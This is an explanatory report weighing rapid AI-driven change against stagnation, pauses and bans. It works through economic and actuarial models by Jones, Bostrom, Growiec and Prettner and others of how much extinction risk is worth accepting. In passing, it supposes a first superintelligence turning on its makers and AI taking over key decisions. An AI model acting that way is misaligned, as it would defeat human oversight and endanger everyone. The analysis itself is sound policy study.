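# Rapid AI-driven change or technological stagnation: which is better, and which values decide

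## The choice and the terms needed to state it

Artificial intelligence may speed up science, medicine and economic growth, but it may also cause larger disasters than any earlier technology could. Economists, philosophers and AI developers disagree about whether the speed is worth the danger. Some think a period of rapid change, in which AI makes technology and the economy advance several times faster than in recent decades, would be better than stagnation, a lasting state in which technology and living standards stop improving. Others would not risk a safe and familiar world for rapid change.

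Consider a 40-year-old woman who can expect to live about 40 more years. If the world stays as it is, she will consume as much at 80 as she does today, and medical knowledge will be the same. If AI instead brings decades of change within a few years, she may become much richer and see cures for the diseases most likely to kill her. She will also face volatility, meaning large and hard-to-predict swings in incomes, jobs, institutions and safety, and there is some chance that everyone, including her, will die. Her choice depends on the size of that chance, how much she values extra income and years of life, whether she cares about people not yet born, and what exactly life without rapid change would be like.

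### What "rapid" means

The usual claim is that AI could compress most or all of a century of progress into about a decade. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made this claim about biology and medicine in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay on how things might look if everything goes right. He argues that roughly one major discovery a year accounts for more than half of the progress in biology, and that most of these discoveries are new tools for measuring or altering living things. The same few people tend to make them, and they often could have been made sooner. Biologists knew of CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, from the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a tool for editing genes. If a shortage of talent limits discovery, a vast supply of talent from AI might raise the rate tenfold, producing 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years.

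Amodei is very sceptical that 100 years of progress could happen in one year, because cells take days to grow, trials on patients take years, and some discoveries depend on others. He calls his predictions guesses. His essay also raises the possibility of a life expectancy of 150 years and, as a "dream scenario", economic growth of 20 per cent a year in the developing world. The website AI for Less Suffering quotes these passages.

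MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, extend the claim to technology as a whole and judge it more likely than not, provided that nobody agrees to slow AI down. They start from a standard equation for how research turns into technology:

growth rate of technology = α × S^0.75 × A^−2.4

S is total research effort, A is the level of technology already reached, and α is a constant. The exponent on S is below one because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent on A is negative because ideas become harder to find as the easy ones are used up. If effort grows at 4 per cent a year, technology growth settles at 0.75 × 4 / 2.4, or 1.25 per cent a year. For technology to grow ten times faster, effort must first jump about 21-fold and then grow by 40 per cent a year to keep up that pace as ideas get harder to find. Over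 ten years, effort would increase roughly 600-fold.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect far more than that, about a ten-million-fold increase even in a scenario they call conservative, so they think the claim holds with a generous allowance for slow experiments and scarce equipment. The size of that allowance depends on the equation. In a footnote, they try a version in which the returns to extra effort fall off much faster (logarithmically). The same ten-million-fold increase then gives only a little more than the tenfold speed-up, and they concede that the case is no longer clear. The exponents also come from data for 1930 to 2015, when human researchers did the work.

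Neither forecast has a calendar date. Amodei's decade begins once "powerful AI" exists, which he summarises as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". MacAskill and Moorhouse's decade begins soon after AI systems can collectively do almost all the thinking that research requires.

To show what such a decade would be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse compress the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. Astronauts reach the Moon in mid-1929, less than four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. The bomb falls on Hiroshima three months after the Manhattan Project begins. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. If everything sped up equally, history would simply run faster, but better machines do not make people think or negotiate ten times faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the effect to living through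 the past century awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. They argue that fast progress would strain human decisions in particular, but do not conclude that it would be worse than the normal kind. Much of the volatility in the woman's second world would come from this strain.

Rapid technological progress need not bring equally rapid economic growth. *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, an essay by the Stanford economist Charles Jones in the Summer 2026 issue of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, treats an acceleration in growth as distinctly possible but likely to be slow because of "weak links", meaning that the step machines do worst limits the output of the whole process. The blog Conversable Economist, in *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), reports one of his illustrative calculations. In it, AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up about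 half of the economy's inputs, and total output rises by 19 per cent. Jones has also worked out much faster scenarios. In the fastest one discussed in Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), growth reaches 13 per cent a year by 2040, whereas the blogger expects at least 30 per cent. Ten years of growth at 13 per cent would multiply income by 3.4, and ten years at 30 per cent by almost 14.

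### Four alternatives to rapid change

What the woman gives up by refusing rapid change depends on what she gets in its place. The debate often runs four answers together.

Stagnation in the strict sense means permanent zero growth, and few people defend it. H.F. defended it in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources. H.F. described a world without human-level AI or radical life extension, in which people live and die within about a hundred years for the next 10,000 years or more, and asked why humanity could not accept it. In January 2024, H.F. added a note saying that permanently stalling technology no longer seemed realistic. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), an earlier paper by the same economist, uses zero growth as a simplifying assumption in the first of its two models, where people use AI for a chosen time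 and then consume a constant amount forever.

Ordinary growth has raised average income per person in the United States by about 2 per cent a year since 1870, through electrification, antibiotics, the computer and the internet. At that pace the woman would be 2.2 times as rich at eighty as at forty. Jones's second model compares AI with this path. It yields a risk cutoff, the highest probability of catastrophe at which going ahead is still judged better than not going ahead. For an AI that brings unlimited consumption but does not lengthen lives, and for a middling degree of caution, the cutoff is about 7 per cent. Replacing 2 per cent growth with zero in Jones's formula, with everything else unchanged, doubles the cutoff to about 14 per cent. Rapid change is therefore easier to defend against stagnation than against ordinary growth.

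A temporary pause in frontier AI would stop only the development of the most capable models. An open letter of March 2023 called on laboratories to halt the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed a pause of perhaps ten years, described in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Manufacturers would switch from making chips that can train new frontier models to making chips that can only run existing ones. Members of the group argue in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible* that countries could keep benefiting economically from the models they already have. If they are right, even a ten-year pause would not be stagnation.

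Writers also use looser terms. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it, and the term does not imply that the restraint is permanent. Some 2026 calls to slow frontier AI reject a pause. Amodei, for example, wants a slower pace but considers stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

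A permanent ban has no end date, but it can be narrow. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would permanently outlaw artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human capabilities, and create a federal department to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Electric cars, vaccines and weaker AI could still improve under such a law. Some proposals fall between a pause and a ban. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods, want a treaty of unlimited duration. Yet the philosopher Nick Bostrom notes that they seem to favour building it after a very long delay (Bostrom, 2026, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*).

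An argument against one of the four options (zero growth, a temporary pause, a permanent ban and ordinary growth) may not apply to the others. The prospect that poor countries would stay poor forever is a reason to reject zero growth, but hardly a reason to reject a six-month pause. Bostrom points out that 170,000 people die every day, many of whom superintelligence might one day save. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban, because the loss of life would never end, whereas a pause would lose only the people who could have been saved without the delay. The fear that a rival country would cheat applies to both the pause and the ban, but is irrelevant to whether ordinary growth is good enough.

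### The terms of the comparison

The *expected value* of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A gamble with an 80 per cent chance of 60 more years of life and a 20 per cent chance of immediate death has an expected value of 48 years, which is more than a guaranteed 40 years.

Many people would still refuse that gamble, and economists model this refusal as *risk aversion*. Bostrom's example is a coin flip that either doubles a person's remaining lifespan or kills her at once. Few would take it, even with an extra year of life added. Gamma (γ) measures how fast the value of each additional unit falls as a person has more. Doubling a person's consumption halves the value of her next dollar when γ is 1 and cuts it to a quarter when γ is 2. Jones applies gamma to consumption and tries values from about 1 to 3, whereas Bostrom applies it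 to years of life and uses 0.26, so their values can't be compared directly.

The *discount rate* is the percentage by which a benefit's weight falls for each year it is delayed. At 3 per cent, a good year of life forty years from now counts for about 30 per cent of a good year today. Bostrom uses the rate only for pure impatience, because his models account separately for the chance that a person dies before the benefit comes.

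That chance is the *mortality hazard*, the probability per year of dying. If it stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard. Healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries face a hazard of about 0.07 per cent a year, so someone who kept that hazard for ever could expect to live around 1,400 years. Because quality of life also varies, health economists count in *quality-adjusted life-years* (QALYs). Ten years in a state of health with a weight of 0.7 count as seven QALYs.

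*Existential risk* is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A permanent tyranny would qualify even if it killed nobody, but a plague that killed half of humanity would not if a full recovery were possible. Jones and Bostrom mostly model only the case in which everyone dies.

Delay affects the two main kinds of danger differently. *State risk* builds up for as long as a condition lasts, so a 0.1 per cent yearly chance of nuclear catastrophe grows to about 9.5 per cent over a century. *Transition risk* arises once, during the move from one condition to another, like a 5 per cent chance that the first superintelligence turns on its makers. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* traces the distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and the term "transition risk" to Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. Delay gives researchers time to reduce the transition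 risk, but the state risk keeps accumulating in the meantime. Bostrom likens this trade-off to a heart patient's decision about dangerous surgery.

The last pair of terms concerns whose welfare counts. On a *person-affecting view*, the only effects that matter are those on people who exist or will exist whatever we choose. On an *impersonal view*, the welfare of all possible future people matters, including those whose existence depends on the choice. Suppose that humanity dies out next year, so a girl who would have been born in 2300 never is. Her missing life is a loss on the impersonal view but not on the person-affecting view. A plague that kills a random tenth of humanity and a one-in-ten chance of extinction are equally dangerous to the woman of forty. Jones's calculations treat the two alike, though he grants that many people feel they should be treated differently. Bostrom's *Optimal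 Timing for Superintelligence* covers only the interests of existing people, and he warns in the preface to its forum version that an all-things-considered verdict on timing would need to include other factors.

### What each kind of evidence can settle

A model shows what follows from given values and probabilities. Jones declines to say whether society should shut AI down and instead studies how the answer changes with the assumptions. In Bostrom's simplest model, launching superintelligence lengthens the average remaining life as long as the chance that it kills everyone stays below 97 per cent. A commenter in the discussion thread *Bostrom's Footnote 21 seems innocuous* objects to treating this as an "acceptable" risk, since the model shows only what raises life expectancy under its own assumptions. Models of long-run survival have the same limit when they cover future generations. People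 who distrust the probabilities can use a rule that needs none, such as minimax regret, which picks the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best available outcome.

The inputs have to come from elsewhere. Historians can test whether great inventions raise the growth rate and study how people fared in past upheavals and stagnations, but they have no record of how often civilisations survive building superintelligence. Observers of deployed AI can check whether it is improving output and health and what harm it does, although a system that behaves well today is weak evidence about a far more capable successor. Surveys can show how much danger people say they would accept, and so how cautious a realistic gamma should be, but they can't establish whether the girl of 2300 counts.

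## Higher living standards against the risk of extinction

Governments put a price on small risks of death to decide how much to spend on safer roads and cleaner air. *The AI Dilemma* (Jones 2024) applies the same method to AI. US officials value preventing one death at about $10 million, or $250,000 per year of life for a 40-year-old who has 40 years left. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in it. Nearly all of the paper's results depend on this ratio and on gamma, which measures how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

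### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simpler model, while a powerful AI runs, consumption grows at a yearly rate g and humanity faces a yearly chance δ of extinction. Both the growth and the risk end when society switches the AI off. All the growth and risk arrive at once, so the discount rate does not affect the result.

Jones measures how good a year is with a standard utility function, where c is consumption and today's level counts as 1:

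u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1−γ), or ū + log c when γ is 1

Being dead has a utility of zero. The constant ū makes being alive better than that, and Jones chooses it so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption whatever gamma is. This gives a ū of 6 when γ is 1, 7 when γ is 2 and 6.5 when γ is 3. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is then

v(c) = u(c) / (c × u′(c))

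where u′(c) is the value of one more unit of consumption.

One more year of AI brings a chance δ of losing u(c). It also brings growth worth g × c × u′(c). Society should keep going as long as the gain is larger than the expected loss, and stop at the consumption level c* where the two are equal:

v(c*) = g/δ

Richer people have more to lose and less use for the next dollar, so v rises with consumption and the stopping point eventually comes.

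If growth is 10 per cent a year and the yearly risk of extinction is 1 per cent, the ratio g/δ is 10, so the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, up from six today. With log utility, v(c) is 6 + log c, which reaches 10 when log c is 4. Consumption must rise 55-fold to get there, whereas American income per person has risen about 18-fold since 1870. The 55-fold rise takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33 per cent. With a gamma of 2, v(c) is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 1.57 times today's. The AI then runs for 4.5 years, at a total risk of 4 per cent. With a gamma of 3, it runs for 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2 per cent.

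If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the ratio falls to 5, below the 6 that a year of life is already worth, so the AI should never run, even for people with log utility. Under the formula, running the AI stops being worthwhile at a yearly risk of 1.67 per cent (10 divided by 6). The ideal running time for log utility falls from 40 years at 1 per cent to less than 7 years at 1.5 per cent. Jones calls his two risk figures "completely made up". Nobody knows the yearly risk to within half a percentage point, so even people who were certain of their gamma could not use the formula to decide.

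The acceptable risk of extinction also depends on income. At a gamma of 2, a person who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 times her consumption, and should accept a yearly risk of up to 4 per cent for 10 per cent growth. Someone who consumes twice the average should accept no more than 0.8 per cent. In *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, Jones suggests that poor countries may therefore tolerate more risk than rich ones. He also notes that the entrepreneurs who design AI may be more willing to take risks than the average person. Because everyone shares the risk, whoever decides applies one gamma and one level of income to everybody else.

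### Why unlimited wealth adds so little

At a gamma of 2, the utility of a year of life is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. Utility is 6 today. It would rise to 6.5 if consumption doubled and to 6.9 if consumption grew tenfold, but it can never exceed 7. Even unlimited wealth from AI would therefore make a year of life only one-sixth better, and half of that gain comes from the first doubling, which ordinary growth of 2 per cent a year produces in 35 years. At a gamma of 3, the whole gain is one-twelfth.

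Under log utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. Utility therefore has no ceiling, and an AI that brought infinite consumption would justify any risk short of certain extinction. Any gamma below 1 has the same implication. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics concentrates on values above 1. This is a reasonable way to choose between utility functions, but it means that a judgement about extreme gambles helps set gamma, which is supposed to be the basis for judging such gambles.

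On the same curve, losses of income lower utility sharply. At a gamma of 2, halving a person's income lowers her utility from 6 to 5, a loss as large as the gain from infinite wealth. She should be indifferent between keeping her current income and taking a coin flip that would either make her infinitely wealthy or halve her income. Yet Jones assumes that everyone has the same consumption and that AI either succeeds for everyone or kills everyone. His results therefore leave out the volatility of a rapid transition, including lost jobs and failed institutions, which could cancel much of the gain from growth for cautious people.

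### A single gamble against growth or stagnation

Jones's second model replaces the yearly danger with a single risk at the moment of adoption. If humanity survives, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year for ever. Without AI it grows by 2 per cent. The formula for the risk cutoff is

cutoff = 1 − (welfare without AI) / (welfare with successful AI)

For a gamma of 2, total welfare per person alive today works out as

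W = 7/r − 1/(r + g)

where r is the effective discount rate, made up of impatience minus the birth rate plus the mortality hazard. Jones sets it at 2 per cent, half of which is the mortality hazard. The term 7/r is the welfare of people who live at the ceiling of the utility function from the start. The other term is what they lose by not being infinitely rich yet, and faster growth shrinks it.

Without AI, W is 350 − 25, or 325. With AI, it is 350 − 8.3, or 341.7. The cutoff is therefore 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9 per cent. Jones gets a cutoff of 35 per cent for a gamma just above 1 and 1.9 per cent for a gamma of 3.

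True stagnation means that g is zero without AI. Welfare without AI is then 350 − 50, or 300, and the cutoff at a gamma of 2 rises to 1 − 300/341.7, or 12.2 per cent. At a gamma of 3, the formula is W = 6.5/r − 0.5/(r + 2g). Welfare is 300 under stagnation and 322.7 with AI, so the cutoff rises from 1.9 to 7.0 per cent. These stagnation figures, the table's two zero-growth columns and its whole row for a gamma of 1.5 are this report's own calculations, using Jones's other inputs.

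| Gamma | AI brings 10% growth, 2% without it | AI brings 10% growth, 0% without it | AI also halves mortality, 2% growth without it | AI also halves mortality, 0% growth without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 44% | 57% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 10% | 19% | 34% | 40% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 12% | 29% | 34% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 7.0% | 26.5% | 30% |

If the alternative to AI is stagnation, the cutoff rises by about a quarter for people with near-log utility but almost quadruples for people with a gamma of 3. Cautious people get most of their benefit from the first few percentage points of growth. At a gamma of 2, moving from no growth to 2 per cent adds 25 units of welfare, while moving from 2 to 10 per cent adds fewer than 17. Someone can therefore dread stagnation and still see little reason to accept the risks of AI, as long as ordinary growth continues.

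### When AI also lengthens lives

An AI that could speed up growth fivefold might also cure cancer and heart disease. Jones supposes that it cuts the mortality rate from 1 to 0.5 per cent a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The cutoffs then jump to 57, 29 and 26.5 per cent for gammas of about 1, 2 and 3.

Jones explains that lower mortality and extinction risk are "in the same units". Extra wealth adds less and less utility as people get richer, but an extra year of life counts in full, and the 150th year is as good as the 50th. Extinction is one more way for a person to die, so a smaller chance of dying from cancer offsets a larger chance of dying from AI. The extra growth hardly matters by comparison. If AI halved mortality but left growth at 2 per cent, the cutoff at a gamma of 2 would still be 26 per cent, by the same formula.

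Two assumptions keep these figures high. First, in Jones's world without AI, incomes grow for ever but people never live any longer. Unchanging lifespans fit stagnation, but ordinary growth has always come with better medicine. If ordinary medicine could halve mortality just as quickly as AI, the cutoff at a gamma of 2 would fall to about 4 per cent. A realistic figure lies between 4 and 29 per cent, depending on how much sooner AI would provide the cures. Second, Jones assumes that people are not risk-averse about years of life.

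Greater patience can raise or lower the cutoff. Suppose AI brings infinite consumption at once but does nothing for mortality. When Jones lowers the discount rate before mortality from 1 per cent to −0.45 per cent, the cutoff at a gamma of 2 drops from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent, and it approaches zero as the effective rate does. The cutoff falls because patient people have a longer future to lose, while the gain in each year is still capped. If AI also halves mortality, the same change in the discount rate raises the cutoff from 30 to 91 per cent. The effective rate is then 0.55 per cent a year without AI and 0.05 per cent with it, so the future with AI carries about eleven times as much weight.

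The 91 per cent figure depends on a discount rate that is negative only because Jones subtracts the birth rate, so most of the extra weight belongs to people not yet born. To address a related worry, that lower mortality permanently raises population growth, Jones considers a simpler world in which a fixed number of people are born each year. In that world, a utilitarian who does not discount at all would accept a risk of up to 50 per cent to double everyone's lifespan. The formula can also be limited to people alive today, with no births and no impatience. At a gamma of 2 and 10 per cent growth, the cutoff is then 52 per cent if AI halves mortality and 3.5 per cent if it does not. A person-affecting view can therefore justify a very large gamble for longer lives, but in this model only an impersonal view justifies a risk of 90 per cent.

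### What anyone knows about gamma

The economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) test values of gamma from 0.7 to 2 in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They say this range comfortably covers the reasonable estimates, citing Hall, Chetty and Guvenen, and settle on 1.5 as realistic. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) also puts measured gamma at around 1.5 but gives no source. With that value, Jones's formula gives a cutoff of about 10 per cent if the alternative is ordinary growth and 19 per cent if it is stagnation.

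It is doubtful that such estimates apply to extinction. Growiec and Prettner warn that a person's wish to smooth consumption over time may have little to do with how cautious she is about human extinction, and they call this use of the utility function "uncharted territory". In addition, economists estimate gamma from the modest income changes that people experience, while Jones's results depend on the shape of the curve at consumption levels many times higher than today's, which nobody has observed.

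Growiec and Prettner then ask how much risk a social planner, an imagined decision-maker who weighs everyone's welfare, would tolerate. They assume that AI raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, and that this requires AI to take over the important decisions because human managers and politicians would be too slow. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, the planner tolerates up to a 45 per cent chance of immediate extinction with log utility, 0.28 per cent with a gamma of 1.5, and about 0.001 per cent with a gamma of 2. If AI were instead certain to end humanity eventually, the planner with a gamma of 1.5 would accept the takeover only if the end came at least 196 years later. If the danger kept rising as people got richer, the planner would never accept it.

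The 0.28 per cent looks like strong evidence for caution, since Jones's formula gives 10 per cent at the same gamma. But most of the difference comes from the value of life. Growiec and Prettner set the utility of bare subsistence equal to that of death, and their results imply a starting consumption of about 47,000 times subsistence. For someone who consumes $40,000 a year, subsistence would be less than a dollar a year. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at a gamma of 1.5, against the six that Jones derives from official American figures. If six replaces 430 and their growth and discount rates stay the same, the tolerated risk rises from 0.28 to about 16 per cent. (Both the 430 and the 16 are calculations made here.)

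Their comparison across gammas has the same problem. The implied value of a year of life rises from 11 years of consumption with log utility to 430 at a gamma of 1.5 and 47,000 at a gamma of 2, so it changes along with gamma. Jones keeps the value at six throughout, so his table is a better guide to the effect of gamma alone. Even so, lowering gamma from 2 to 1.5 doubles his cutoff against ordinary growth, and the evidence cannot rule out either gamma.

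### Spending to reduce the risk

People can use a cutoff to decide whether to accept a given risk, but they may be able to lower the risk first. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much reducing the risk is worth. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person. Spread over two decades, that would justify spending roughly 5 per cent of GDP a year, if the spending removed the risk. As a benchmark, Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up nearly 4 per cent of GDP in response to a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. He acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that 4 per cent was not clearly the right amount.

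In his model the best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of remaining life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1 per cent. Jones assumes a cautious effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1 per cent and a remaining life worth 180 years of consumption. The product of the three is 1.8 per cent. In his full calculation, gamma is 2 and the danger arrives after ten years. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. Under these assumptions, the best share to spend is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for the decade, or 8.3 per cent if the initial risk is only 0.5 per cent.

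Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 per cent, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026) in an article for Stanford's business school. In a third of the runs the best amount was zero, because the risk was very small or the money would have achieved too little. The weakest input is the effectiveness of spending, which Jones lists among his open questions. The case for spending something holds under a wide range of assumptions, but the 8 per cent average depends on guessed inputs.

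Growiec and Prettner get much larger figures. With log utility and 30 per cent growth, their planner would permanently give up 87.5 per cent of consumption to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This sacrifice is smaller than it sounds because, at that growth rate, the remaining eighth would exceed today's total consumption in about seven years.

### Waiting to reduce the risk

Delay could also lower the danger if researchers use the time well. Houlden adds this possibility to Jones's switch-off model in a forum post, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*. He first lets the economy grow by 2 per cent a year whenever the AI is off. In the case where this matters most, the ideal running time falls from 37 years to 15. He then tries a six-month pause before running an AI that brings 30 per cent growth and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, assuming the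 pause lowers that risk to 0.95 or 0.9 per cent. The pause is worthwhile only if utility is weakly curved and either the discount rate is low or the risk falls by the larger amount. In the best case, it raises the discounted value of the future by 3.27 per cent. Where it does not help, it lowers that value by about 0.4 per cent.

Houlden also lets the planner choose the length of the pause, with the yearly risk falling by 10 or 20 per cent for each year of waiting. At the 10 per cent rate, a five-year pause lowers the yearly risk from 1 to 0.6 per cent, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27 per cent. He originally concluded that no pause was worthwhile if utility was strongly curved. In August 2025 he added a correction explaining that his code had settled on local instead of global optima. New code finds worthwhile pauses that were missing from the table, so the original conclusion should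 be disregarded.

Jones's one-time model offers another check, calculated here for a gamma of 2 and an initial extinction risk of 5 per cent. If AI brings faster growth but doesn't lengthen lives, a one-year pause with ordinary 2 per cent growth is worth it if it lowers the risk to 4.9 per cent or less. The required reduction is small because cautious people gain little from faster growth. If AI would also halve mortality, the pause has to lower the risk to about 4.4 per cent or less, because some of the people who die during it would otherwise have lived much longer. Neither calculation shows that a pause would make AI safer, and Houlden thinks that a pause without investment in safety research is unlikely to do so.

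### A tenth of humanity or a one-in-ten chance of extinction

Jones's second model counts people not yet born, but it still treats a 10 per cent chance of extinction as equal to a plague that is certain to kill 10 per cent of people. This is because it assumes births are a fixed percentage of the population. If a tenth of humanity dies, a tenth fewer children are born in every later year, so the plague removes a tenth of the future population. A real population can recover from a plague within a few generations, which preserves most of the later future, but it cannot recover from extinction.

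Jones acknowledges that the common instinct that extinction is worse could lead to more conservative cutoffs. Growiec and Prettner offer an explanation for this instinct, based on work by the economists Robson and Samuelson on how evolution shapes attitudes to risk. If a random tenth of each generation dies before having children, slightly larger families make up the loss. If each generation instead runs a 10 per cent risk of dying out together, only 12 per cent of such populations survive twenty generations. Each individual faces the same odds in both cases, but natural selection favours those who are more afraid of the shared risk. This may explain the instinct, but it does not show that people are right to follow it.

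harsimony builds the asymmetry into the model by letting the value of additional people diminish as the population grows. Losing a tenth of humanity then costs less than a tenth of the total, while losing everyone still costs all of it. In an example where AI raises population growth from 1 to 2 per cent a year, the accepted risk is 52 per cent when every additional person counts equally. It falls to 36 per cent when value rises with the logarithm of population, and to 8 per cent with a still more cautious function. The direction is plausible but the numbers are fragile. For the logarithmic version, harsimony sets today's population to 1, whose logarithm is zero, and zero is also the value of extinction. The present population then counts for nothing, and only its growth matters.

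Jones's spending paper uses a cleaner method. It adds a separate term for the welfare of future generations, which extinction would destroy. Even a modest value for this term raises the average best share of GDP to spend from 8.1 to 18.4 per cent. The same idea can be applied to the cutoffs. Suppose that later generations matter nine times as much as everything Jones already counts in the world with AI, and that AI would make no difference to their lives if humanity survives. At a gamma of 2, the cutoff against ordinary growth then falls from 4.9 to 0.5 per cent, and the cutoff against stagnation falls from 12 to 1.2 per cent. But if the alternative is permanent stagnation, later generations would also be poorer without AI. If AI improved their lives in the same proportion as the lives already in the model, the cutoff against stagnation would return to 12 per cent.

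## Longer lives against the risk of dying sooner

In Jones's calculations, longer life raised the acceptable risk far more than extra wealth did. Bostrom bases his whole analysis on health and lifespan. He compares building superintelligence to surgery for a patient with advanced heart disease. Without surgery, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small but rising daily risk of a fatal attack. Surgery carries a much higher risk of death on the operating table, but if it works, the patient gains many healthier years. Bostrom rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette because refusing to play roulette keeps a person safe, while people who decline superintelligence still die, usually within a few decades.

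Comparing rapid AI development to heart surgery is apt in one respect, since people will also die without it. But the comparison makes AI development look more urgent than it is, because the heart patient has months left and the average person has about 40 years. Surgeons also learn from earlier patients, while everyone alive would face the risks of AI at the same time.

Bostrom takes the person-affecting view, so the loss of later generations does not make extinction worse in his models. He also counts only the length and quality of people's lives. In *full speed ahead*, the mathematician Haggstrom calls this focus single-minded and uncharacteristic. Bostrom had argued in 2003 that, on an impersonal view, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they lower existential risk.

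### Now or never

The simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Bostrom gives the average person 40 more years without it, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (just over 30). If the launch succeeds, rejuvenation medicine holds everyone's mortality hazard at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, for a life expectancy of 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching lengthens the average life when

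(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

The cutoff is therefore 97.1 per cent. If success brought only 60 years instead of 1,400, it would be 33.3 per cent. The general formula is

x < 1 − (q0 × m1) / (q1 × m0)

where m0 and m1 are the yearly hazards before and after a successful launch, and q0 and q1 are the quality of life before and after. If life also became twice as good, the 60-year cutoff would rise to 66.7 per cent.

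The sum assumes that everybody receives the longer life, which at least one reader of the forum version doubted. Suppose that only one person in ten gets 1,400 years and the rest still get 40. The cutoff for the average life is then 77 per cent, and if only one in a hundred benefits it is 25 per cent. For the people left out, no risk is worth taking. (These figures, and those in the next paragraph, are calculations made here.)

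Other readers objected that some outcomes are worse than death. Whoever controls a superintelligence might keep everyone else in permanent servitude, and the medicine that extends good lives could also extend miserable ones. If such a life lasted 1,400 years and each year were as bad as a normal year is good, every percentage point of that risk would lower the acceptable risk of extinction by two points, so a 10 per cent chance would lower it from 97 to 77 per cent.

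### How long to wait

People can also choose when to launch. Waiting gives researchers time to make superintelligence safer, but some of the people alive today die in the meantime. In Bostrom's first timing model, the risk of catastrophe starts at p0 and falls by a fixed percentage each year, so that at time t it is p0 × e^(−rt). The rate r is 0.105 if safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year. If the launch comes at time t, a person alive today can expect to live for

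E(t) = (1 − e^(−m0 t)) / m0 + e^(−m0 t) × (1 − p0 e^(−rt)) / m1

years. The first term is the time she can expect before the launch. The second is the chance that she is still alive, times the chance that the launch succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow (1/m1). E(t) is highest at

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p0 (m0 + r) / (m0 − m1) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time to launch is now. Putting t* into the formula for the risk gives a simpler rule, which is to launch once the risk has fallen to

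p* = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + r)

The starting risk affects how long people should wait, but not this threshold for how much danger they should accept when the wait ends.

With 40 years left, a person's annual chance of dying, m0, is 2.5 per cent. If safety improves by 10 per cent a year, the threshold is a risk of 0.0243/0.1304, or 18.6 per cent. At that point, another year of work would lower the risk by about 2 percentage points. But each person would also have a 2.5 per cent chance of dying before the launch. Since the launch has an 81 per cent chance of success, this would lower her chance of reaching the new era by about 2 percentage points, cancelling the gain.

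If the risk starts at 50 per cent, it takes 9.4 years to fall to the threshold. Waiting that long gives the average person an expected 910 years of life, compared with 700 for launching at once and 813 for waiting 20 years. A starting risk of 20 per cent justifies a wait of about eight months. A risk of 10 per cent is already below the threshold, so any wait would shorten the average life.

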